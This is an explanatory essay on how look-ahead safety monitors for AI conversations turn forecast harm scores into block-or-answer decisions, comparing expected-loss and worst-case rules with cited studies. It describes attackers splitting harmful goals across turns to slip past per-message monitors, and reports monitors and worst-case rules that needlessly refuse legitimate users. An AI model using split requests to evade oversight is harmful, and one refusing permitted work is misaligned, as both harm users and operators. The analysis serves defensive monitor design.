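# Choosing an aggregation rule for monitors that forecast misuse in conversations

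## What does a look-ahead monitor compute, and what choice does it leave open?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies offer these models to the public as assistants that answer questions and write code. An assistant that can also use other software to carry out whole tasks is called an agent. Some users want help harming other people, for example by breaking into an account. Operators therefore add a monitor, a second program that reads the conversation and can stop a reply before it reaches the user. Many monitors judge only the latest message or the conversation so far. A look-ahead monitor also forecasts how the conversation may continue, and decides whether to intervene before harm occurs.

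At each turn its work has five steps:

1. Read the conversation so far, including the reply that the model is about to send.
2. Simulate N continuations, usually by having a language model write them. Each possible continuation is a branch.
3. Score the branches. A judge model reads each one and gives it a harm score, a number for how harmful that continuation would be.
4. Aggregate, which means turning the N scores into one decision by some fixed rule, the aggregation rule.
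5. Act. The two basic actions are to answer (let the reply go out) and to block (withhold it).

Step 4 can reverse the outcome by itself. Suppose a monitor samples twenty branches, and the judge scores nineteen of them 0.02 and one 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most operators would let the conversation pass if they used the average, about 0.07, but stop it if they used the maximum, 0.95. Neither the simulation nor the judge settles which number the monitor should act on, and decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several conflicting rules for making that choice.

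### Why look ahead at all

A user who wants something harmful can ask for it in pieces, each of which an honest person might send. For example, an agent could steal a payment by looking up a supplier's invoice and, ten minutes later, changing the account number on the payment, even though each step on its own is routine bookkeeping.

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, measured how much it helps an attacker to split a harmful goal over several turns. They put 132 harmful goals to three models twice, once as a single request and once through a simulated user who worked towards the same goal over several turns. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help with 9.85% of the single requests and in 86.36% of the conversations. The figures were 0.76% and 42.42% for Qwen3-4B, and 0% and 14.39% for GPT-5-mini. Part of the rise may come from the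 number of turns, since a conversation of about four turns gives a model four chances to give harmful help instead of one. But for Qwen3-4B, four independent chances at 0.76% would give a rate of only about 3%. All three are small models, well behind the best of late 2026, so the gap between single requests and conversations matters more than the levels, which probably do not carry over to current systems.

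Checking each step separately does little against attacks that are split across steps. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that AgentSpec, a tool that compares every action of an agent with hand-written rules, does not fire on these attacks because each action can satisfy its rule.

A monitor can also detect split requests without forecasting, by looking back over the whole conversation. Wang and colleagues built one, DART, that tracks how a model's internal state drifts as the conversation grows. On one set of split-up attacks, it flagged every harmful conversation and 12% of the harmless ones. A quarter of the attacks still succeeded, because DART only adds a warning to the conversation and some models continued despite it. On a second set, where one or two harmful instructions sat inside an otherwise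 ordinary task, it flagged between 60% and 85% of the attacks, depending on the model. Forecasting can give an earlier warning, because a monitor that reads only the past has to wait for the request that reveals the harm, and by then the model may have answered all the others.

*Speculative Safety Honeypot*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a complete look-ahead monitor. It borrows from speculative decoding, which speeds up language models by having a small model draft the next few words and a large one check them. Here, several small models predict the agent's next few steps, and the predictions form a tree with the present moment at its root. The tree grows in the background while the agent works. When the agent takes its next step, the system compares that step with the predictions, prunes the tree and corrects what remains. For example, if one branch has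 the agent copying a customer list and mailing it to a stranger, the system removes that branch when the agent closes the list without copying it. This keeps false alarms down because an alarming future counts only while real events are compatible with it. The system then judges risk from how the whole tree changes, which is meant to make it less dependent on the precision of any single detector. However, the tree's many scores must still be reduced to one decision about whether the agent's next action goes ahead.

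Simulating a tree of possible futures is also slow. Wang and colleagues did not have the honeypot's own models, so they rebuilt its structure with a small off-the-shelf model that sampled three futures at each step, two actions deep, and judged them. The simulation added about 6.7 seconds per step, while the agent itself needed only 3.9. Their version doesn't show how accurate the original is, but the delay matters here because it keeps N small, which makes the estimate coarse. With three branches, the smallest share above zero that a monitor can count is one third. To estimate a one-in-a-hundred danger, it needs far more samples or some other kind of estimate.

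### Forecasting the user and forecasting the model

A conversation has two authors, and a forecast can be about either of them.

In *OnePred*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "next-query prediction" to mean predicting what a user will ask next from the preceding dialogue alone, and they note that the task lacks dedicated benchmarks. Such prediction works fairly well for ordinary errands. In *Proactive Dialogue Model with Intent Prediction*, Luo (2026) fitted a small statistical model to a standard collection of task dialogues, and its five best guesses covered 79% of what users wanted next on held-out turns. Unlike people running errands, however, an attacker has a reason to hide where the conversation is heading.

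Monitors that simulate whole conversations face a further difficulty, because a language model has to play the user and may not behave like a real one. *AutoSim* (2026), a study of simulated users for search systems, reports that the model wrote 37.5 words per message where real people wrote 12.8. A classifier could tell the two apart with an AUC of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and no rewording of the instructions brought that below 0.85. The simulated queries also almost never retrieved the passages that real queries did. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real conversations from the WildChat collection averaged 4.31 turns, while simulated ones averaged between 3.55 and 8.62, depending on the simulator. If a monitor's simulated conversations run twice as long as real ones, it may well find harm in turns that hardly any real user would reach.

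The model's side of a conversation is easier to forecast because the operator can run the model, or one much like it, as often as the budget allows. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) train a monitor for half-written replies on the average harm score of sampled endings. Most of the measured evidence on forecasting monitors also concerns the model's side, either the rest of a reply or an agent's next actions. The honeypot belongs in this group because its tree holds the agent's actions, not the user's messages. These results do not transfer to forecasts of users without further argument, because a reply ends within seconds, while a user's purpose may not show for another five turns.

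Forecasting further ahead is less reliable, even in the easier case. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven models forecast whether actions in recorded agent runs would break safety rules, up to six actions ahead. Several of the models caught a markedly smaller share of the risky actions when forecasting beyond the next action, though the decline was not perfectly steady.

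A forecast has no effect until a rule ties it to an action. Zhao and colleagues compared agents with no forecast, agents that could choose to consult one, and agents behind a gate that stopped any action with a bad forecast. On office-style digital tasks, optional advice lowered one agent's safety score from 76.8 to 73.4 out of 100, while the gate raised it to 85.1. The gate improved that score for all four models tested, but used about six times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). On simulated household tasks, the gate raised the share of tasks finished with confirmed safety for one model and lowered it for the other three. So binding the decision to the forecast is not enough, and how the forecast becomes a decision also matters.

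### The standing example

A user asks how password recovery tools work. The question is ordinary and a full answer is useful, but the same answer would help someone open another person's file. Suppose the monitor forecasts four ways the conversation could continue.

| Branch | Probability | Loss if the monitor answers | Loss if it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| The user's own locked file | 0.30 | 0 | 2 |
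| An authorised security test | 0.09 | 0 | 2 |
| Another person's file | 0.01 | 100 | 0 |

Loss measures how bad an outcome is, and p is the probability that the current user will misuse the reply, here 0.01. Only the ratios between losses matter. In this table, helping one misuser is as bad as turning away fifty legitimate users.

The figures are invented and simplified. The 100 should cover only the harm that the reply adds. Guo and colleagues apply a similar test to their scenarios, keeping only those in which the model helps more than a web search or a standard reference would, and a general account of password recovery might not pass it. Assigning 0 to blocking a misuser assumes that the misuser gives up, but they may rephrase and try again. The 2 is also the same for the student and the person locked out of their own tax records, although the student can open a textbook instead.

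Loss also differs from a harm score, because the judge scores only the text. An authorized security tester and a thief may write almost the same messages, so a judge could reasonably give both branches 0.9, even though answering the tester causes no loss.

### Two ways of applying a rule

A monitor can turn its forecast into a decision by combining the branch scores into a single number and comparing it with a threshold. Published systems often work this way even when they simulate no branches. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) raises a warning when the probability of harm within the next few turns passes a set level, and *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) holds or blocks an agent's action at thresholds calibrated on safe runs. Monitors that only look back also use single scores. *Cognitive Firewall*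 (2026) describes a line of defences that reduce the whole history of a conversation to one score.

Alternatively, the monitor can apply the rule separately to the losses from answering and the losses from blocking, then take the action with the smaller result. The calculation then includes the losses from blocking directly, whereas with a single number and a threshold, those losses affect the decision only through someone's choice of threshold.

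The two procedures can disagree, even with the same rule and the same forecast. Suppose a perfect judge scores the three legitimate branches 0 and the fourth 1, and the rule is to take the probability-weighted average. With p at 0.01, the collapsed score is 0.01, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the monitor answers. Comparing losses leads to the same decision, because answering has an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 = 1 and blocking has one of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. If the conversation becomes more suspicious and p rises to 0.05, the collapsed score is 0.05 and the monitor still answers under the threshold. But the expected loss is now 0.05 × 100 = 5 for answering and 0.95 × 2 = 1.90 for blocking, so the monitor should block if it compares losses.

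The collapsed and loss versions of the worst-case rule, which takes the action whose greatest possible loss is smallest, can also give different answers. In the standing example, both versions block. The highest harm score is 1, above any threshold an operator would set, and the greatest possible loss is 100 from answering and 2 from blocking. If the legitimate user could instead be a nurse locked out of a patient's medication record, a refusal could cause a loss of 150. The collapsed version would still block, because the highest harm score is still 1, but the loss version would answer, because blocking now has the greater possible loss.

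A threshold can work if the losses are the same in every conversation, because an operator can then calculate the threshold that gives the same decisions as comparing losses. With the losses in the table and a perfect judge, the threshold for the average is near 0.02, far below 0.5. For the worst-case rule, any threshold between 0 and 1 works, because a perfect judge's highest score is always either 0 or 1. Thresholds become a problem when losses vary between conversations, or when a vendor supplies a score and a threshold together and the people using them don't know what losses the vendor assumed.

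### Counting the mistakes

The loss of 2 in the table falls on legitimate users when the monitor intervenes in their conversations. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate conversations in which this happens.

A safety score is hard to interpret without a measure of how many tasks the agent finishes. Zhao and colleagues inverted the forecasts for an agent running behind their gate. Its safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but its score for finishing tasks fell from 82.4 to 13.7, and an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule.

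Guo and colleagues saw a milder case of the same thing. When GPT-oss-safeguard, an open safety classifier from OpenAI, screened the user's messages, the share of harmful conversations with Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.36% to 29.55%, but needless refusals in harmless conversations rose from 8.90% to 55.48%. Their own monitor, TrajSafe, did better on both measures, with 9.85% harmful conversations and 11.64% needless refusals. Its training reward falls when a conversation ends in harm or when the monitor interferes with a harmless goal, so its training covered both columns of the loss table. The comparison somewhat favors TrajSafe because the test scenarios came from the same collection as its training data, though it also beat the classifier on tasks from a separate benchmark.

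The effect of a false positive rate on actual people depends on the base rate, the share of all conversations on a service that are misuse. Each estimate of p describes one user at one moment, but if a monitor's estimates are sound, they average out to the base rate over all conversations. Test sets tend to have a base rate of about a half, far higher than the operator of a public assistant would expect in its own traffic. Guo and colleagues tested on 132 malicious and 146 harmless scenarios, and one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used pairs every harmful conversation with a harmless one.

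Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 conversations and catches every misuser, with a false positive rate of 10%. If half of the conversations are misuse, it intervenes 5,500 times, and 5,000 of those interventions affect misusers. If 1% are misuse, the same monitor intervenes 1,090 times, and 990 of those interventions affect people who did nothing wrong.

A low base rate also makes accuracy misleading. At 1% misuse, a monitor that never intervened would be right in 99% of conversations. Zhao and colleagues found this problem in their recorded agent runs, where most actions were safe and a forecaster could have respectable accuracy while missing a substantial share of the dangerous ones.

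## What does it mean to act on expected harm?

A monitor acts on expected harm when it takes the action with the smaller expected loss, meaning the average loss over the branches, weighted by their probabilities. If only one kind of branch is harmful, the calculation reduces to comparing p with a single number. Write H for the loss from answering a misuser and C for the loss from blocking a legitimate user. Answering has an expected loss of p × H and blocking has one of (1 − p) × C, so the monitor should block when

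p × H > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + H).

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability, at which both actions have the same expected loss. In the standing example it is 2/102, or about 2%. When p is 0.01, the monitor answers, because answering has an expected loss of 1.00, compared with 1.98 for the other action.

Doctors have long used the same reasoning. *The threshold model revisited* traces the medical version to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating a patient. In the machine learning paper *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives a general formula for any two-way decision and points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment even when it is probably legitimate.

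In the general formula, H is the loss that blocking prevents, which may be less than the full harm. The running example assumes that a blocked misuser gives up. If four in ten rephrase and succeed, blocking a misuser leaves an expected loss of 40 and prevents only 60. The break-even then rises to 2/62, or about 3.2%, so a block that is easy to get around is worth using less often.

### How severity moves the break-even

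With C fixed at 2, the break-even falls almost in proportion as H grows.

| Loss from misuse (H) | Break-even probability | Decision at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Answer |
| 100 | 2.0% | Answer |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | Block |
| 100,000 | 0.002% | Block |

Averaging can be a strict rule, even though a small probability shrinks a large harm. At H = 100,000, one misuser among 50,000 legitimate users is enough to justify blocking all of them. Hardly any message is enough to show that misuse is less likely than that, so a monitor acting on expected harm would refuse nearly everyone who asked.

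The break-even also rises with C. If the legitimate user is the nurse, for whom a refusal does 150 units of harm, and H is 100, the break-even is 150/250, or 60%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) handles this case by setting a separate threshold for each record when the harm from mistakes differs between records. By the same formula, a threshold of 0.5 implies that both mistakes do equal harm.

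### How StreamGuard estimates expected harm

StreamGuard, the monitor for half-written replies that Kavumba and colleagues built, scores each reply as it streams to the user. They define the value of a prefix, the part of the reply written so far, as the expected harm score of the finished reply:

V(prefix) = the average of judge(prefix + ending), taken over the plausible endings.

The partial reply "To open her account, first you" contains nothing harmful yet, but it has a high value if most of its likely endings are harmful. If the reply so far is only "The", its value is low because almost anything could follow.

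It is impossible to average over every possible ending, so Kavumba and colleagues sample sixteen. Four models (two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Qwen2.5) each generate four endings, and a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, scores every completed reply from 0 to 1. If twelve endings score 0.9 and four score 0.1, the estimated value is 0.7. They use several models because models respond differently, and one that refuses too readily, for instance, would make dangerous prefixes look safe.

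Writing sixteen endings after every token would be far too slow in a live conversation, so they do the sampling in advance and train a single model to predict the average from the prefix alone. The training loss is cross-entropy, which is smallest when the prediction equals the mean of the targets for prefixes that the model cannot distinguish. At the end of a reply, where nothing remains to forecast, the target is the dataset's own label. The monitors they timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, whereas live simulation added several seconds per step in Wang and colleagues' work.

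Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which looks for the point at which a reply has already become unsafe. On 813 unsafe replies, the largest StreamGuard model missed 4.9% and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 7.9%. Their false positive rates on harmless replies that resemble harmful ones were almost equal, at 4.5% and 4.6%. Forecasting therefore caught more harm without wrongly flagging more harmless replies, at least on these tests. They also tried other ways of aggregating the sixteen scores, including the maximum, and kept the mean for its overall balance.

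StreamGuard computes an expected harm score, which is not yet an expected loss. By default, it treats a prefix as unsafe when the score is above 0.5. If the score were the probability of misuse, that threshold would suit an operator who considers blocking a student exactly as bad as letting someone break into an account. For training, Kavumba and colleagues sample endings only for unsafe prompts, because in their data only those prompts lead to unsafe replies. A monitor of whole conversations cannot take this shortcut, because when a misuser splits a request into pieces, each prompt may look safe.

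### The case for averaging

One argument for the rule is consistency. Suppose a monitor blocks one user at p = 1.5% and answers another at p = 8%, with the same H and C for both. Swapping the two decisions would reduce the expected harm from 8 to 1.5 and the expected blocking loss from 1.97 to 1.84. Using one break-even probability for all conversations with the same H and C prevents this.

That argument does not determine the break-even. Minimizing total loss over many conversations puts it at C / (C + H).

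Totals are less persuasive when the harm is rare and enormous. If H = 100,000 and p = 0.001%, just below the break-even, an operator who answers 10,000 such conversations has roughly a 90% chance of no harm and a 10% chance of at least one disaster, so the actual total is unlikely to be close to the average. A defender of the rule can reply that H was set too low if recovery from a disaster would be impossible, but this reply works only if someone can put a finite number on that disaster.

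Averaging also uses more of the evidence. The maximum of sixteen scores is 0.95 whether one branch scores 0.95 or all of them do, but the average is higher for a conversation in which every branch ends badly than for one in which only a single branch does.

*Rational decision making in medicine* offers a more theoretical defense: apart from expected utility, no known theory of choice meets every axiom that mathematicians have set out for rational decisions. This defense is weaker than it sounds, because people who want a more cautious rule usually reject one of the axioms, the requirement that a part shared by two gambles should not affect the choice between them.

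Expected loss also gives operators a way to choose between monitors. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators and compared their expected losses. Each model's loss was its false positive rate times the share of harmless content, plus its miss rate times the share of harmful content times the relative loss from a miss. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items, yet it had the lowest expected loss when harmful content was rare. But it does worse than a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, with the standing example's losses, where a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm. At 1% misuse, OLMo's expected loss per conversation is 0.37 times the loss from blocking one legitimate user, compared with 0.23 for Qwen and 0.50 for never intervening.

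### Are the probabilities calibrated?

A monitor's probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 2% of the users to whom it assigns 2% turn out to be misusers. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is needs calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank cases correctly.

All six general-purpose models that Hu tested were overconfident. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides a model's log-odds by a constant fitted on held-out examples, which moves extreme probabilities towards 50%. It reduced the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu notes that the correction changes no decisions. This is true at a threshold of 50%, because dividing log-odds by a positive number doesn't change their sign, but at a break-even threshold of 2% the correction can change many decisions. With the smallest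 constant that Hu fitted, 2.7, a raw probability of 0.1% becomes about 7%, which moves it from below the 2% threshold to above it.

That 7% is correct only for a population like Hu's test set, where about half the items are harmful. Elkan shows how to convert a probability from one base rate to another. For a service with 1% misuse, the conversion divides the odds by 99, so the 7% falls to about 0.08%. Converting the standing example's 2% break-even in the other direction gives 0.66, so a monitor calibrated on a balanced test set should block only above that score. An operator who applied the 2% directly to such scores would block many legitimate users.

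The conversion assumes that misusers on the live service write like those in the test set and that only their number differs. People trying to get past a monitor will break that assumption by writing differently.

Training can also damage probabilities that start out accurate. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict what happens when a robot arm pushes a cube past an object it must not touch. On unseen layouts, the model's estimate of the danger was off by only 2.4 percentage points. They then trained it further on comparisons in which a truthful judge picked whichever of two described outcomes was closer to what had happened. This moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulation of that push.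 More comparisons would not have helped, because an outcome that never happens can still win a comparison by being closer than its rival.

With the old danger threshold still in place, the retrained model held back safe pushes. A successful push was worth 100 points, and the model earned 3.2 points less per decision than one trained on the same comparisons with a method that accounted for the judge's rule. Most of the loss came from physically impossible outcomes, and without them the loss averaged less than 1 point. This is one robot task and one small model, but a monitor whose simulator learns from comparisons could go wrong in the same way, and its operator would see unexplained blocking.

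### Putting every harm on one scale

StreamGuard's judge can give an ending a score of at most 1, so an ending that helps someone read a roommate's diary may score the same as one that helps someone empty a pension fund. The average therefore mostly reflects how often harm occurs and only weakly how bad it is. The remedy is to estimate severity separately and multiply it by the probability of harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does this for whole models. For each route to misuse, it multiplies the expected number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm per success, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. The unit of harm is fixed in advance but differs between domains, so someone still has to decide how much stolen money is as bad as one injury. A monitor also needs C on the same scale, which requires comparing a student's wasted afternoon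 with these harms.

Multiplying likelihood by severity works only if the severity numbers are proportional to the harm. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) has raters score the likelihood and the severity of harm separately, each from 1 to 7. An operator who multiplied the two ratings would get 14 for both an unlikely catastrophe (2 × 7) and an almost certain nuisance (7 × 2). Ratings like these rank cases, but a severity of 7 need not be three and a half times as bad as a severity of 2.

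Automated judges add their own error to severity estimates. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often twelve commercial models gave dangerous chemical and biological help, and separately how usable that help was. Models that resisted attackers well did not give less usable help when they complied, which is a good reason not to infer severity from frequency. However, the judge model's severity scores averaged 18.4 points above those of three human experts on a 100-point scale, so the paper uses the judge to rank models and not to measure absolute risk. If the judge added 18.4 points to every score, a minor harm that deserved 10 would score about 28, and the monitor would treat it as nearly three times as severe as it is.

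The severity estimate, H, must also describe the same people as p. Suppose nine in ten people who misuse the password answer open a roommate's file, for a loss of 10, and one in ten opens a company's payroll, for a loss of 910. The average loss is 100, as in the standing example. But if the user has mentioned a payroll server, the relevant H is closer to 910 and the break-even probability drops to about 0.2%. The monitor should then block at p = 0.01, even though the probability of misuse has not changed.

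### Sampling the rare branches

A branch that never appears in the sample contributes nothing to the average. If a harmful branch has a probability of 1%, sixteen independent samples will all miss it 85% of the time (0.99^16). In the other 15% of cases, at least one sample is harmful, and with a perfect judge the estimate is at least 1/16, or about 6%. A monitor that sampled sixteen branches live and compared the average with the 2% break-even would therefore block 15% of the time in the standing example, where it should answer. If the true probability were 3%, the monitor should block, but its sample would contain no harmful branch 61% of the time. It would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of drawing a 1% branch at least once, and about 150,000 for a branch at the break-even probability for H = 100,000.

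StreamGuard's training partly avoids this problem. Across many similar prefixes with a 1% danger, most of the sixteen-ending averages will be zero and a few will be too high, but their overall mean is still 1%, and the trained model can learn that mean. It cannot learn about endings that the four models never generate. The sampling temperature of 0.7 makes unusual endings even rarer because it favors likely words.

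Harmful replies can be rare and still happen often enough to matter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

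Their remedy is importance sampling, which looks for harm where it is common and then corrects for having looked there. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample replies from that version, and weight each harmful reply by

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe version).

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. Suppose a harmful branch has a probability of 1% under the original and 50% under the unsafe version. About eight of sixteen samples from the unsafe version will contain the branch, each with a weight of 0.02, so the estimate is 8 × 0.02 / 16, or 1%. Sampling from the unsafe version instead of the original reduces the chance of missing the branch from 85% to about 1 in 65,000.

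Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But 500 is still far too many to draw at every turn of a live conversation. A monitor also can't safely reuse an old estimate, because they found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. The method is more practical for producing training targets in advance, as StreamGuard does with its sixteen endings.

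Importance sampling requires access to both models' probabilities. The unsafe version must be able to produce everything the original can, and it must produce harmful cases often enough to find them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the related problem of estimating how often inputs trigger a particular output, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling did best in their tests on very small models, but they warn that it will probably return zero when examples of the rare case are hard to find. They also tried fitting a curve to the model's internal activity and extrapolating to the rare case, which needs no example but was less accurate.

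Importance sampling also can't correct a simulator's errors about users, because it only estimates the simulator's own probability more precisely. If the simulator makes 1% of these users thieves and the true share is 5%, better sampling will still return 1%, and the monitor will answer when it should block.

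## When should a monitor act on the worst reachable branch?

Acting on expected harm requires an estimate of p, and a monitor's estimate may be little better than a guess. The worst-case rule doesn't need an estimate because it compares only the greatest loss each action could cause. In the running example, the greatest loss is 100 for answering and 2 for blocking, so the monitor blocks whatever p is, even if only one user in a billion is a thief.

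The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. According to MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, Wald introduced the idea of minimizing maximum risk in his first paper on decision problems, and opinions differ on how much it owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) based the theory on two-person zero-sum games, in which one player gains whatever the other loses. The statistician picks a decision and an opponent picks the true state of the world. A minimax solution is a strategy that minimizes the statistician's greatest expected loss, and Wald proved that such solutions exist under rather weak conditions.

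### Blocking at random

Players in these games may randomize, and so may a monitor. Suppose it blocks with probability q. The expected loss is then 2q if the user is legitimate and 100 × (1 − q) if the user is a misuser. Raising q increases one of these and reduces the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

2q = 100 × (1 − q), which gives q = 100/102, or about 98%.

The expected loss is now 1.96 whoever the user is, slightly below the 2 that a monitor risks by always blocking. An opponent who could set p would choose the break-even probability, 2/102, because at that value neither action has an expected loss below 1.96. A randomizing worst-case monitor therefore plans for the value of p at which the better action's expected loss is highest.

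The improvement is small, and repeated attempts can erase it. If the monitor makes a new random draw at each attempt, a misuser who asks 35 times has an even chance of getting at least one answer. Keeping the same draw for each user and request doesn't prevent this, because the misuser can reword the request or open another account. The 1.96 is also only an average over draws, so an operator who wants to rule out a loss of 100 has to block every time.

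### Why assume the worst?

The argument for the worst-case rule combines three claims: an opponent chooses the branch, nobody knows the probabilities, and blocking is cheap.

The worst branch is a sensible forecast if an opponent chooses the branch. A thief who has just received a useful answer does not have a 0.60 probability of moving on to coursework. But most users are not opponents, and even a thief is not playing Wald's zero-sum game, because the thief gains nothing when the monitor turns away a student. The presence of some opponents is also not enough to justify blocking. Even if the operator knew that 1% of users were thieves and that each would do the greatest possible harm, answering would still have the lower expected loss.

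A monitor's probabilities are plausibly unknown, because its simulator may not write like real users, its test set may contain far more misuse than its traffic, and attackers change their methods. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* calls this reason for pessimism ambiguity aversion, and separates it from risk avoidance, the view that worse scenarios deserve more attention in their own right. An operator needs to know which of the two is the reason for caution, because better data on misuse would weaken a case based on ambiguity, but someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes could remain cautious even with perfect data.

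Blocking causes little loss in the standing example, but it can cause more in other cases. If a refusal would cause the nurse a loss of 150, a worst-case monitor answers even at p = 0.9, where the expected loss is 90 from answering and 15 from blocking. The rule can therefore be too permissive as well as too strict, depending on which action has the greater possible loss.

It also ignores how far apart the two greatest losses are. If misuse of the password answer caused a loss of only 2.1, the monitor would still refuse every student to avoid a possible extra loss of 0.1.

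### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, tests the worst-case rule on an everyday choice. Someone in New York has two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. The worst result of going is death and the worst result of staying is a poor job, so under the rule the person must stay, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street. Harsanyi was attacking the philosopher John Rawls's argument that people would use this rule to choose the principles of their society if they did not know their own place in it.

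Harsanyi argues that the rule violates continuity, because behavior can depend entirely on a possibility that the person considers extremely unlikely. In the password question, the monitor answers if p is exactly 0, because answering can do no harm, but blocks if p is one in a billion. That change in p raises the expected harm from answering by a ten-millionth of a unit, yet the monitor switches to an action with an expected loss of almost 2.

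Harsanyi accepts that the rule sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when maximizing expected utility would do about equally well. In the standing example, this is true when p is above or close to 2%. At 1%, blocking has about twice the expected loss of answering, and at 0.1% it has twenty times as much.

A defender of the worst-case rule can object that these comparisons assume a value for p, which the monitor doesn't have. Harsanyi, a Bayesian, would tell the operator to maximize expected utility anyway, using the best estimate available. This advice is safer for a traveler than for a monitor, because the way a traveler makes decisions doesn't change the crash rate. But if a service becomes known for answering password questions, thieves may move to it, and an estimate from last month's traffic will then be too low. That possibility justifies raising the estimate and continuing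 to update it, but it doesn't justify treating a probability of one in a billion like one in ten.

### Gardiner's conditions

Gardiner (2004), writing on the ethics of climate change, defends a worst-case rule only for a restricted set of cases, using criteria taken from Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists the four conditions that Gardiner set out in a fuller version two years later:

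- The decision makers do not know the probabilities, or have only very insecure estimates.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees.
- The alternatives that the rule rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Harsanyi's flight to Chicago does not meet these conditions, because airlines have accident statistics and the traveler cares a great deal about the better job. The example is therefore an objection to the general rule but not to Gardiner's version.

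The password question fails as well. An operator with a few months of traffic can probably make a rough estimate of p. Opening someone's file is a serious harm, but the loss table treats it as equal to fifty refusals, so enough refusals can outweigh it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter reading, due to Aldred, in which some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. A request for help with growing a dangerous pathogen comes closer to such a case. The possible harm is vast and irreversible, nobody has a reliable probability for it, and most people who ask out of curiosity lose little from a refusal. But a vaccine researcher may lose a lot, which would put the condition about gains in doubt.

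That condition also needs care because a monitor imposes a loss on one person to protect another, as when it blocks a student to protect a stranger. In Gardiner's everyday example of insurance, the same person pays the premium and has the cover. The operator may care very little about the student's loss, but the question should be whether the student cares little about it.

Some critics think the restricted rule is unnecessary. According to the encyclopedia, Bognar argues that treating unknown possibilities as equally likely and then maximizing expected utility leads to the same decisions wherever Gardiner's conditions hold. In the standing example, with four equally likely branches, the expected loss is 25 for answering and 1.5 for blocking, so the monitor would block. The usual reply is that equal probabilities create an illusion of control because they turn ignorance into precise numbers.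 A monitor's probabilities would also depend on how the simulator divides the conversation into branches. If it splits the legitimate branches into 99 kinds of homework and repair, the thief's branch gets a probability of 1%, and the monitor would answer under the same procedure.

Other critics go further. *There is no core to precaution* denies that any single decision rule captures precaution. Earlier proofs showed that precautionary rules conflict with reasonable conditions of rational choice, and *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends them to cases where probabilities are unknown and values cannot be compared. Those are the cases in which Gardiner's version was supposed to avoid this conflict, so an operator who adopts it should expect to give up at least one of the conditions.

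### Which branches are reachable?

The condition that outcomes be realistic is the hardest one for a monitor to apply, because almost any conversation could turn to a harmful request. Someone who asks for a muffin recipe could next ask how to poison the muffins. If every possible continuation counts, the highest harm score is close to 1 for every user, so a monitor that compares this score with a threshold must block everyone or no one.

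Comparing losses helps when a user asks for a muffin recipe and might later ask how to poison the muffins. The recipe adds nothing to the poisoning, and the monitor can refuse the later request when it arrives. Comparing losses helps less when someone splits a harmful request into pieces, because each reply looks innocent but contributes something to the harm.

In practice a monitor scores only the branches it samples, and the highest score can rise but not fall as it samples more. Suppose the monitor in the running example has a perfect judge and blocks whenever a harmful branch appears. For the same user, it blocks 3% of the time with three samples and 95% of the time with 300. A larger computing budget makes an average more accurate, but it makes this monitor block more often and raise more false alarms.

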